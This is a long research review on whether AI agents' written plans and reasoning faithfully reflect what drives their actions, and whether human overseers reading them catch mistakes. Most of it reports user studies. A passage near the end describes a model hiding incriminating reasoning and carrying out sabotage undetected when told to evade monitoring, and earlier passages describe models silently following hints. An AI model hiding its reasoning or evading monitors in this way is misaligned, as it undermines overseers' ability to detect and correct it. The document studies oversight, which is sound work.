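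To tell adaptation from drift, an overseer needs to see the agent's actions, each version of its plan with the time it was written, the observation that prompted each change, and what happened to every dropped step. Suppose the coding agent never writes its test. If the log shows that the agent found an existing test for the same bug and revised its plan before moving on, this looks like adaptation. If nothing in the log explains the missing test and the plan still includes it, this looks like drift.

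Even then, the agent may have written a plausible reason for a change it would have made anyway. A stronger test is to rerun the agent from the same point without the event that supposedly prompted the change, as Mouseli and Moayedi did. If the agent still makes the change, the event wasn't the reason.

### Changing the plan to see whether the actions change

The most direct test of causal faithfulness is to edit the agent's written reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces step k of the reasoning with a step that contradicts it, written as do(sₖ = s′ₖ). The agent then continues from the edited step, so its later steps can change too.

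Editing an agent's plan can make the agent seem to follow the plan or ignore it, depending on what the tester changes. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents plans for tasks, such as customer service, where it was useful to look up either of two records first. Paired plans differed only in which record, A or B, they put first. In the retail tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Luna chose A 90.9% of the time with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Deleting the A-first plan therefore reduced how often the model chose A by only 6 percentage points, while swapping the order reduced it by more than 90.

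Deleting the plan had little effect because the plan matched what the agent usually did anyway, so that test alone could wrongly suggest that the agent ignores plans. Reversing the order of the records on the agent's screen alone reduced its default choice of A by 63 to 98 points, depending on the model and the type of task, yet swapping the plan's priority still controlled the choice almost completely. An overseer can infer from the deletion that the original plan made little difference, and from the swap that a new plan could redirect the agent.

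This is strong evidence about one early choice between two harmless options. A single sentence stating the priority had a similarly strong effect in the retail and airline tasks, so the effect doesn't require a plan with several steps. Task completion in these tasks changed by between −6.7 and +5.1 points compared with no plan, and chance could explain all of these differences.

A plan's influence may fade quickly. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) replayed the same actions with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, and compared the model's internal activity. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference fell from 0.453 just before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the next, but in a Qwen model it grew over time. They also warn that removing the exchange shortens the history, and that the agent's later reasoning may repeat parts of the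 plan.

In a separate test, they deleted old messages to save space, and success fell from 56.7% to 22.0%. When they kept the plan but deleted the rest, success was 20.7%. An agent evidently needs more than its plan to carry on with a task, which may be why Liu and colleagues' reminders helped agents that still had the rest of their history.

Timing also matters within a single decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The inserted reasoning substantially affected the agent's preferred action, but less so as the agent came to favour an action more strongly. An overseer who corrects the reasoning late may therefore have little effect on the agent's choice.

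### Robots that write before they move

Some robot models write a short text before each movement, naming the objects in view and the next step. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a "faithfulness gap" in these models, where the robot's movements don't produce the outcome its text describes.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, measured how much the text matters by replacing the names of objects, such as changing "stove" to "cream cheese box" in one task. They changed names in the instruction, the robot's own text, or both, and ran 600 simulated episodes for each combination.

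| Instruction | Robot's written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Correct text put in its place | 59.3% |

The robot's text influences its movements. Putting the correct text back recovered 47.8 points of success, with improvement in all ten tasks. But the text doesn't fully control the robot. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it stayed 38 points below. They also chose tasks in which the robot can work out what to do only from language. In three other sets of tasks, wrong text reduced success by just 3 to 6 points.

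Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, propose a stricter standard for self-driving cars. If someone overwrites the stated decision "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if its view of the road favours staying in lane. The robot arm would fail a standard like this, since it usually completed the correct task despite the wrong text. Foutter and colleagues also note that text and actions can agree perfectly even when the text had no influence, because a model can choose an action without using the text and still write a matching reason.

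Partial control can still be useful to an overseer. Trinh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers used human feedback to rewrite a robot's reasoning once per run, which raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. This is good evidence that people can correct some robots through their written steps. It's less clear that this would work with a long plan, because researchers in these experiments never rewrote a late step in a plan the agent had written itself and then checked whether the agent followed the new step.

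## Can people tell from the written steps what drove the result?

People mostly can't, according to what seems to be the only direct test. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), people read the text that a language model had written while solving a problem and were asked which earlier sentence a later one depended on. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. In the studies of robots and customer-service agents, researchers changed the written steps to find out whether they mattered, but an overseer usually just reads them. Still, some of the test's correct answers are sentences like "Okay, let's see," and the test covers only how sentences depend on each other, which is narrower than what drove the result.

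### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy and colleagues treated each sentence of the model's reasoning as a step. A later sentence depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one, and keeping everything else, makes the model write a next sentence with a different meaning. In symbols, for a model M, a question q, an earlier sentence s_c and a later sentence s_t:

s_c → s_t if and only if M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c)

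Here M(…) is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' writing, so any change had to come from the deletion. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. Ratings of 2 or less counted as a change, and ratings of 8 or more as no change. The researchers left out the ratings in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

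In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how many metres that makes (540). Participants saw the first six sentences of its reasoning, four of them marked as options:

| Sentence | Option |
|---|---|
| 1. "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" | A |
| 2. Restates the number of sprints and their length | B |
| 3. Says that it needs the weekly total | |
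| 4. "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | C |
| 5. "First, let's understand the components here." | D |
| 6. Repeats that he does three sprints, three times a week | |
| Target: "Each sprint is 60 meters." | |

They also got a hint, which was how the target sentence would begin without the correct option: "So first, maybe I should find ..."

The correct answer is C, though many readers would pick B because the 60 metres appear there. Deleting B changes nothing, presumably because the length is also in the problem. When C is deleted, the model's output turns to planning instead of giving the length.

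### What people got right

The 50 questions came from reasoning by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 school-level arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. Both models solved every problem. All 80 participants had a degree and spoke English as their first language, and they could earn a bonus for a high score. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, so they don't seem to have rushed.

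Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Taking the most popular answer to each question helped somewhat, getting 20 of 50 right (40%). Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the popular answer was also right 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, but the results section gives 40%.) So on this test, people who agreed about how a model reasoned were still more likely to be wrong than right.

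Background made no measurable difference. Participants with a master's degree averaged 29% and those with a bachelor's 28%. Those with a background in science or engineering scored 28%, compared with 30% for the others. Neither frequent use of AI nor familiarity with reasoning text helped, though only 12 participants were unfamiliar with such text. Education more generally could still have an effect, because every participant had a degree.

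Which model wrote the reasoning mattered much more. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is worse than guessing, so something in the wrong options evidently attracted people.

### Is this the kind of influence an overseer cares about?

In another question, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The model calculates a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most people traced that question to the sentence that calculates the discounted price. The correct answer was the opening, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model would have gone on to state the total. The opening's influence is real, though strange, but the model had already calculated the $64 before it wrote the question.

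Deleting a sentence sometimes seems only to have postponed it. In a problem about an interrupted download, Levy and colleagues deleted a line in which the model proposed to break the problem into parts. The model then wrote "Let me break it down step by step" where it had previously asked a question about the restart. They counted this as a dependency because the next sentence had a different meaning, although the model might still have reached the same answer by much the same route. They regenerated only the next sentence, so their results don't show how often a deletion changed the answer.

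The test also leaves out some of the most natural dependencies. It can't include the sentence immediately before the target, because a model without randomness would write that sentence again if it were deleted. It can also miss a dependency on a fact that appears twice. If an agent's notes record in two places that a file is locked, deleting either note may change nothing, even though the agent would move the file if both were gone. Arithmetic problems have this redundancy because the model can always look back at the question.

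People did better on some links between calculations. In a problem about a dance class, the most popular answer correctly traced "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" to the earlier "Let me calculate 25% of 16." The 29% figure is therefore good evidence that people can't predict how a model's wording depends on its earlier wording, but much weaker evidence that they would miss the step that decided an outcome.

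### Finding the step that changes the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead measured how much each step influenced the final answer. They had a model continue its reasoning 50 times from just before each step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer. These counts estimate the probability of reaching that answer before the step is written (V) and afterwards (Q). The difference, A = Q − V, is the step's advantage, the same quantity that is used in training to decide when an option should end.

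In a geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first, about the problem setup, didn't change the probability. The second, about the coordinates of one point, uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 0.52 to 0.94. The wording of the remarks doesn't make it obvious that only the second mattered.

Steps like that are rare. In a small Qwen model, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than 0.1. Responses to easy problems, including those from GSM8K, were the least likely to contain such a step. Many of the texts that Levy and colleagues used may therefore have contained no decisive sentence for people to find.

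Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could pick out the decisive steps by reading. The best untrained judge did better than chance but scored far below the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task did well on reasoning that led to a wrong answer, where 55–60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% for importance were decisive. For reasoning that led to a right answer, only 8–16% were. Part of this gap may arise because the decisive step in a wrong response is often at the very end, where the model states its answer, and is easy to spot. No people took part, so we don't know whether a human reader would do better.

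A step can have zero advantage even when the argument depends on it. If the model would almost certainly have written an equivalent step anyway, writing this one doesn't change the probability of success. Advantage is useful for finding the point that decided whether a run succeeded or failed. To find out what would happen without a step, someone has to remove it and rerun the model.

### From sentences to plans

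A plan has fewer and larger steps than the reasoning in these experiments. An overseer can check the log for a step like "Write a test that reproduces the bug", but not for one like "let me break this down". So people may be much better at judging which steps of a plan matter, and we shouldn't apply the 29% to plans. But they could still misjudge a plan's effect. The customer-service agent that Li and colleagues tested usually looked up record A first whether or not a plan included that step, and a reader would naturally have assumed the plan was the cause.

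A useful next experiment would be to show people an agent's plan, ask them which step would change what the agent does if it were removed, and check their answers by rerunning the agent with steps removed. No published study seems to have done this.

The closest evidence is *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), in which Lim, Shin and Hong showed 50 people solutions in six formats. Participants looked for a change of approach in each solution and picked the step that led most directly to the answer. The table shows four of the formats. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

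| Format | Noticed a change of approach | Agreement on the key step | Preferred this format overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 58% | 0.30 | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 60% | 0.26 | 26% |
| Ordered subproblems | 56% | 0.19 | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 64% | 0.11 | 14% |

Dividing the solution into a plan or subproblems didn't help people agree on what mattered, and may have made it harder. With 50 people spread over several problems, the differences between formats could be due to chance. Lim and colleagues also didn't measure which step really was the key one, so agreement wouldn't show that people were right. Still, if a plan made the important step obvious, agreement should have been well above 0.26. Readers may look for different things. In interviews described in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some people started with the model's plan, others started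 with its key assumptions, and others watched for signs of trouble such as repetition.

### Readable text and accurate text

Reasoning text that is easy to follow isn't necessarily what improves a model's results. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small language models on different kinds of reasoning text and had 100 people rate how readable each kind was. Raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 was the best training material for three of the four models, yet people rated it the hardest to read. They gave it 3.46 out of 5 for whether they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for summaries and 4.84 for correct solutions written by a simple program. The program's solutions were among the worst for training.

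This finding about training material means that developers can't assume the text that helps a model most will also be clear to people. It doesn't establish that hard-to-read text describes a model more accurately. We also can't use the ratings to judge which text described a model accurately, because the most readable solutions weren't any model's reasoning.

More worryingly, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that people were most likely to say an explanation helped them understand how an AI reached its answer when a different AI had written it. The study showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and maths problems, with 25 people for each type of explanation. After each problem, people rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the raw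 reasoning texts, 64.0% of the summaries and 83.0% of the explanations written afterwards to justify the answer. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the explanations in this last group, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answer.

The raw text may have helped. People who saw it judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance in groups of 25.

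### Unfaithful text can still be informative

To test whether reasoning text reveals what influenced an answer, researchers often add a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is A. Models often switch to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. When Du and colleagues added such a hint to moral questions, the share of responses with at least one decisive step fell from 58% to 15%, so most of the reasoning no longer affected the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model that had a measured probability of 97% for its final answer at the first step, then wrote ten more steps of correct arithmetic. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may not help either. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five AI models tried to predict how another model would respond to altered questions, and they did no better with that model's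 explanations than with the transcript alone.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test. It argues that an account that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful, because a model's computation may not fit into a step-by-step story. In a follow-up, *State over Tokens* (2025), Levy and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that the text is an important part of the process that produces the answer but not a faithful explanation of it.

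The most practical reply is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR argued that a model can use a simple hint without writing about it, but has to write down reasoning it can't do otherwise. To test this, METR made the hints harder to use. One was an email exchange about a riddle in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The riddle's solution is 11, and adding 4 gives 15, the answer to the real question.

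Across 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. A separate model that never saw the clues read the reasoning and detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue had been used. It correctly identified 96.2% of the runs without one. It also detected about 99% of cases with simple clues that the models could use without writing anything, although the models often didn't acknowledge those clues in their reasoning. However, METR strongly prompted the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

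These results don't contradict people's poor scores on the sentence test. METR's detector had to answer one yes-or-no question about a whole text, which is much easier than working out which sentence caused which. The detector was also an AI model with a carefully developed prompt, and METR didn't test whether people could do the same.

Newer models may reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of coded messages in the text and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, a view that fits METR's argument. Overseers should therefore take a suspicious line in the reasoning seriously, but finding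 none is little reassurance when the agent could have done the same thing without writing anything down.

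## Does seeing the plan or the steps help people catch a language-model agent's mistakes?

Seeing the plan or the steps often doesn't help people catch an agent's mistakes. In an experiment with 248 people, those who could only watch trusted an agent's flawed plans about as often as its sound ones. In a much smaller experiment, a display meant to make mistakes easier to find didn't help people catch more of them, and people were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted. But students found more mistakes in maths solutions when a clearer display let them step through the reasoning. Noticing a mistake should be easier than the task Levy and colleagues set, which was to work out which sentence influenced which, but it still seems to be hard when each step takes a lot of work to check.

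### Plans that looked fine

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people carry out six simulated everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as buying a currency.

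About half of the people could edit the plan before the agent started, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Separately, about half could control the execution by approving each action, giving feedback or replacing it with their own. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. All four groups judged the plan, so the experiment tests whether taking part helps, not whether seeing a plan helps.

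The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. They counted a person's trust in a plan as calibrated if the person trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. They counted trust in a result as calibrated if the person trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one.

| What people could control | Plan quality (1–5) | Correct results | Calibrated trust in the plan | Calibrated trust in the result |
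|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% | 51% | 66% |
| The execution | 3.8 | 53% | 50% | 65% |
| The plan | 3.6 | 47% | 50% | 64% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% | 50% | 65% |

The last column leaves out tasks on which someone had made the plan worse. On average, people who could edit the plans made them slightly worse, a statistically significant change. The other differences between the groups' averages were not significant.

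Three of the six original plans were sound, so trusting every plan would score 50% for calibrated trust, and people scored almost exactly that. They judged finished results a little better. In the group with no control, 66% of judgements about results were calibrated, compared with the 54% they would have scored by trusting every result.

The figures for that group also show how little people's trust had to do with what the agent went on to do.

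| Task | Original plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the sound ones 87% of the time. The flawed plans were for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so participants should, if anything, have been more careful with them.

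He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant left most plans as they were because "they looked fine". The flaws were also hard to see. The currency plan put buying euros and selling dollars under one main step, which would look correct to anyone who had forgotten the tutorial's rule that the agent could do only one action per step. The agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

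The scoring is also a rather poor guide to whether people should have trusted a plan. It counted the credit card plan as flawed because the plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, yet the agent got the right result 78% of the time. It counted the trip plan as sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who trusted the trip plan were therefore scored as well calibrated, even though the question was whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome.

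### What people gained by stepping in

Editing helped a little with the currency plan. Nobody got a correct result when they couldn't edit it, and 10% to 13% did when they could. But editing made the three sound plans worse, partly because a plan that already scores 5 can't improve. It also made the results worse in the alarm task, where they were correct 75% and 82% of the time in the two groups that could edit, compared with 95% and 89% in the two that couldn't.

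Controlling the execution helped people most on the trip task, where they could reject the wrong itinerary. Correct results rose from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan and from 3% to 22% among people who could, though more than three-quarters of the trips still went wrong.

Even a perfect review of the plans would have missed many mistakes. Of 717 runs whose plan scored 5, 235 ended in a wrong result. In nearly all of these, the agent either got a detail of an action wrong or failed to produce a valid action, and neither mistake is visible in a plan.

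People with no control were the most confident in both the plan and the execution. Those who could edit plans were significantly less confident in the planning, and those who controlled the execution were less confident in the execution. This lower confidence may have been more realistic, since the agent failed about half the time. Involvement in both stages also increased the workload. Editing plans affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while controlling the execution affected effort and how well people felt they had done.

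### Do people change the plans they are shown?

Many coding agents now have a "plan mode", in which the user and the agent agree on a plan before the agent changes anything. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a plan mode for spreadsheets using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested it with 24 people. Each person did one task with plan mode and a similar one without it. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then showed a plan of up to seven steps.

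Only 10 of the 24 people made any change to the first plan, and only two edited it in the plan pane, although 14 said they liked being able to. They were much more willing to answer questions, directly answering 88 of the agent's 99. In plan mode, 37% of the new requirements people gave came in reply to a question, and 7% came after they saw a plan. Asking people what they want may work better than showing them a plan and waiting for objections. However, the questions came first, so people may have had little left to add by the time they saw the plan.

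People asked for fewer rounds of corrections after using plan mode (1.4 on average, compared with 2.2), but the finished spreadsheets were much the same. The tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, had no single right answer, so the study can't show whether people missed mistakes, and some of those who left the plan unchanged were probably right to do so.

In the experiment by He and colleagues, by contrast, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one. They had six plans, a tutorial about editing and a small bonus for each good plan. How often people change a plan evidently depends on the situation, and someone approving an agent's plan during a busy workday may behave differently from either group.

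### Three ways to display what a web agent did

People often check an agent's work only after it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent browses the web and runs code while a person can watch, take over or edit its plan. The system's trace lists the planned steps, describes every action and keeps screenshots.

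In the first study, people ran several tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and working out the price of aquarium tickets. Of the 31 attempts that weren't cut short by time limits or technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result. People found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

The researchers then designed three shorter displays, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

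- **Flowchart:** boxes for the agent's main actions, with arrows for their order. A frame around several boxes marks a repeated task, such as reading the reviews of six different hikes.
- **Citation:** a short text that gives the answer, the reasons for it and a brief account of the process. Clicking on an underlined phrase opens the evidence.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, such as that a train search covered only Fridays. Below it is a list of assumptions the agent made, for instance that a museum membership doesn't need to cover guests.

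The flowchart breaks the agent's work into a sequence of steps, so it is closest to the kind of decomposition that people expect to help. The specification also divides the job, but into requirements that the answer has to meet.

The agent used GPT-4o. Participants saw a task it had already finished and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say they didn't have enough information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

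| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds | 2.08 |

The evidence that the specification works best is weak, because each display had its own three tasks, two of them with wrong answers, and the specification may have had mistakes that were easier to catch. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23. A simple test of 9 against 15 gives a p-value of about 0.08, even if we ignore that the tasks differed and that each person made several judgements.

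People also spent the most time on the specification and opened the full trace more often with it (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). Some found it confusing to see requirements without an account of what the agent had done, so they opened the trace to find out. This extra checking may have helped them as much as the checklist did.

### Why a reasonable process reassures people

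When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. Six of the 12 participants gave this kind of reason. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Another believed an answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

They were using real evidence, since an agent that takes sensible steps is more likely to get the task right. But as with the subgoal labels in the restaurant game, the description of a sensible step may not show that the agent carried it out wrongly. If an agent has to find the cheapest hotel for a weekend in May, the summary "Open the booking site, enter the dates, sort by price" is the same even if the agent entered dates in June.

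The steps did help when the agent's approach was wrong. One task required the agent to check whether a reviewer had a child, and a participant caught the mistake because the agent never did. Another participant became suspicious whenever the agent took a different route than they would have. The steps had an advantage here over the subgoal labels, which couldn't directly reveal a missing step.

Simply having evidence to look at also reassured some people. Several believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something, and some didn't open all the screenshots that supported a claim.

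### More confidence, but no more mistakes caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most useful parts of the three displays. The new display kept the full trace and added a short summary, a list of requirements and a list of assumptions. Clicking on any requirement or assumption led to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted.

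Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. This time the agent used GPT-5. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web themselves. The table includes some counts calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
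| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Accuracy was four points higher with the new display only because people rejected fewer right answers. They caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays. They caught them about 40 seconds faster with the new one, but this difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

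The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and an overseer could have used that doubt to decide which answers to check again. With the new display, people were about equally sure in both cases. But the averages for wrongly accepted answers come from only 11 judgements per display, and the interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes zero, so a larger study might not find the same change.

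The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers made the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A real system that relied on the agent's account could show the same false ticks. Ticks could easily make people more confident without giving them any new evidence.

Far stronger models have followed GPT-4o and GPT-5, and GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when He and colleagues published their experiment. Better agents make fewer mistakes, but people may not catch a larger share of those that remain, because the mistakes may be subtler and people who rarely find one may stop looking.

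### Taking part as the agent works

Some researchers argue that people should be involved while the agent is working, when they can still change its course. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, an agent built to allow this. Pista pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it explains what it did and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask about the step or correct it. If a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them and keeps the old version for comparison.

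Sixteen people did one spreadsheet task with Pista and another with an ordinary version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. People clearly preferred Pista and felt more in control with it. Asked to explain what the agent had done, they made more relevant points after using Pista (4.38 on average, compared with 2.94, p = 0.015). Their corrections were about half as long with Pista, because they could point to the step they wanted to change.

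People completed about the same share of subtasks with Pista (53%) as with the ordinary agent (50%). They found 2.12 problems per session with Pista (34 across all sessions) and 1.75 with the ordinary agent (28 across all sessions). Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and the counts include problems that the tool itself pointed out. They also don't say how many problems there were, so we can't tell what share people caught.

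Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people caught errors they would have missed in a review afterwards. Several participants said this, but it's hard for people to know what they would have missed, and no group reviewed the same steps after the agent had finished. Participants also trusted Pista more. Sabouri and colleagues regard this as a good sign because the trust came from checking, but it may not be, since one participant said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" because they trusted Pista more.

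*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by a different He, reports something similar. The team gave 13 people plans for answering questions that needed several steps of searching and calculation. The plans could contain errors, and people had to fix them and get the right answer. Each plan appeared as a diagram of subtasks, and people could edit it, run any subtask separately and inspect the result. Ten of the 13 checked the plan carefully before running it.

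Early in the session, people checked intermediate results carefully, but later they trusted the system's editing help more and accepted results that merely looked plausible. The researchers attribute this to tiredness, which is believable because sessions lasted between 70 minutes and almost three hours. Both versions of the system showed an editable plan, so the study can't show whether seeing the plan helped. The version with more ways to edit led to slightly worse plans.

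Even if a person spots a mistake in a plan and asks for the right correction, the system may still give a wrong answer. He, Kim and colleagues tested this without human participants, by giving a language model broken plans for maths problems along with instructions for repairing them. When a step was missing, the model reached the right answer 86% of the time if it rewrote the whole plan, but only about 13% of the time if it saw and rewrote just the selected part.

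### Displays that helped people find errors

The best evidence that visible steps help comes from school maths. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked university students to check step-by-step solutions to word problems. Each of the 125 students in the analysis saw ten solutions in one of four formats. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit. The students decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

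| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One step at a time, with coloured highlights | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram of quantities and calculations | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text at both tasks. The differences in time could be due to chance.

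The first column could be misleading by itself, since a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. The second column is more convincing because that student would still have to find the faulty step. The diagram raised the score in the second column by 19 points, a large improvement for a change in layout.

There are still reasons for caution. Zhou and colleagues print the same overall test result for accuracy, identifying the faulty step and time. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, although the separate comparisons between formats do differ. Nine out of ten tasks in the study contained a mistake, but real agents make mistakes less often, and people are probably less alert when mistakes are rare. The plain text also had steps, so the study compares good and bad ways of showing steps but doesn't test whether showing steps is better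 than showing none.

A diagram worked best here, although the flowchart worked worst with the web agent. The maths diagram contained nearly everything needed to check it, so a student could confirm in a second or two that 10 tiles of 6 inches make 60 inches. A box in the flowchart might describe the agent searching a website, but to check that, people had to open a screenshot, find the right part and perhaps visit the site to see what the agent had overlooked.

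### What a check costs

The idea that people weigh the effort of checking comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues. As Sabouri and colleagues summarise it, explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer manageable to check. When checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth, people accept the AI's answer. On this view, people who accept a wrong answer may have decided, perhaps without much thought, that checking wasn't worth the trouble, so they aren't necessarily careless or easily fooled.

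A simple formula makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be how likely the person thinks a mistake is, d the chance that a check would find it, L the loss if it gets through and c the cost of checking. Then checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a mistake, a check would find 80% of mistakes, and a missed mistake would take an hour to fix. A check then saves 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average. In the controlled test of Magentic-UI, people took around four minutes to catch a wrong answer, so checking would be barely worthwhile.

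Showing the steps can change both how long a check takes and how worthwhile it seems. Links and highlights make checks quicker, which should lead to more checking. But a sensible-looking plan can also make a mistake seem less likely. If the person now thinks the chance of a mistake is only 2%, they expect a check to save less than one minute on average, so a four-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. If the real chance is still 10%, the plan has made them worse at overseeing the agent, even though each check is easier. Both effects may have occurred in the controlled test, where people seemed to work faster but were more confident and caught no more mistakes.

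### Timing, control or cost?

The studies with better results might differ from the others in when people see the steps, whether they can change them or how easily they can check them. No experiment here tests these differences separately. For example, Pista pauses at every step, accepts corrections and displays the formula, while the ordinary agent did none of these.

The maths study suggests that people don't need early access or control to find mistakes. The students saw finished solutions and couldn't change anything, yet the better displays helped them. Pista gave people both early access and control, and any improvement in the problems they found was small and uncertain. To prevent harm, though, an overseer must notice the mistake in time and be able to intervene.

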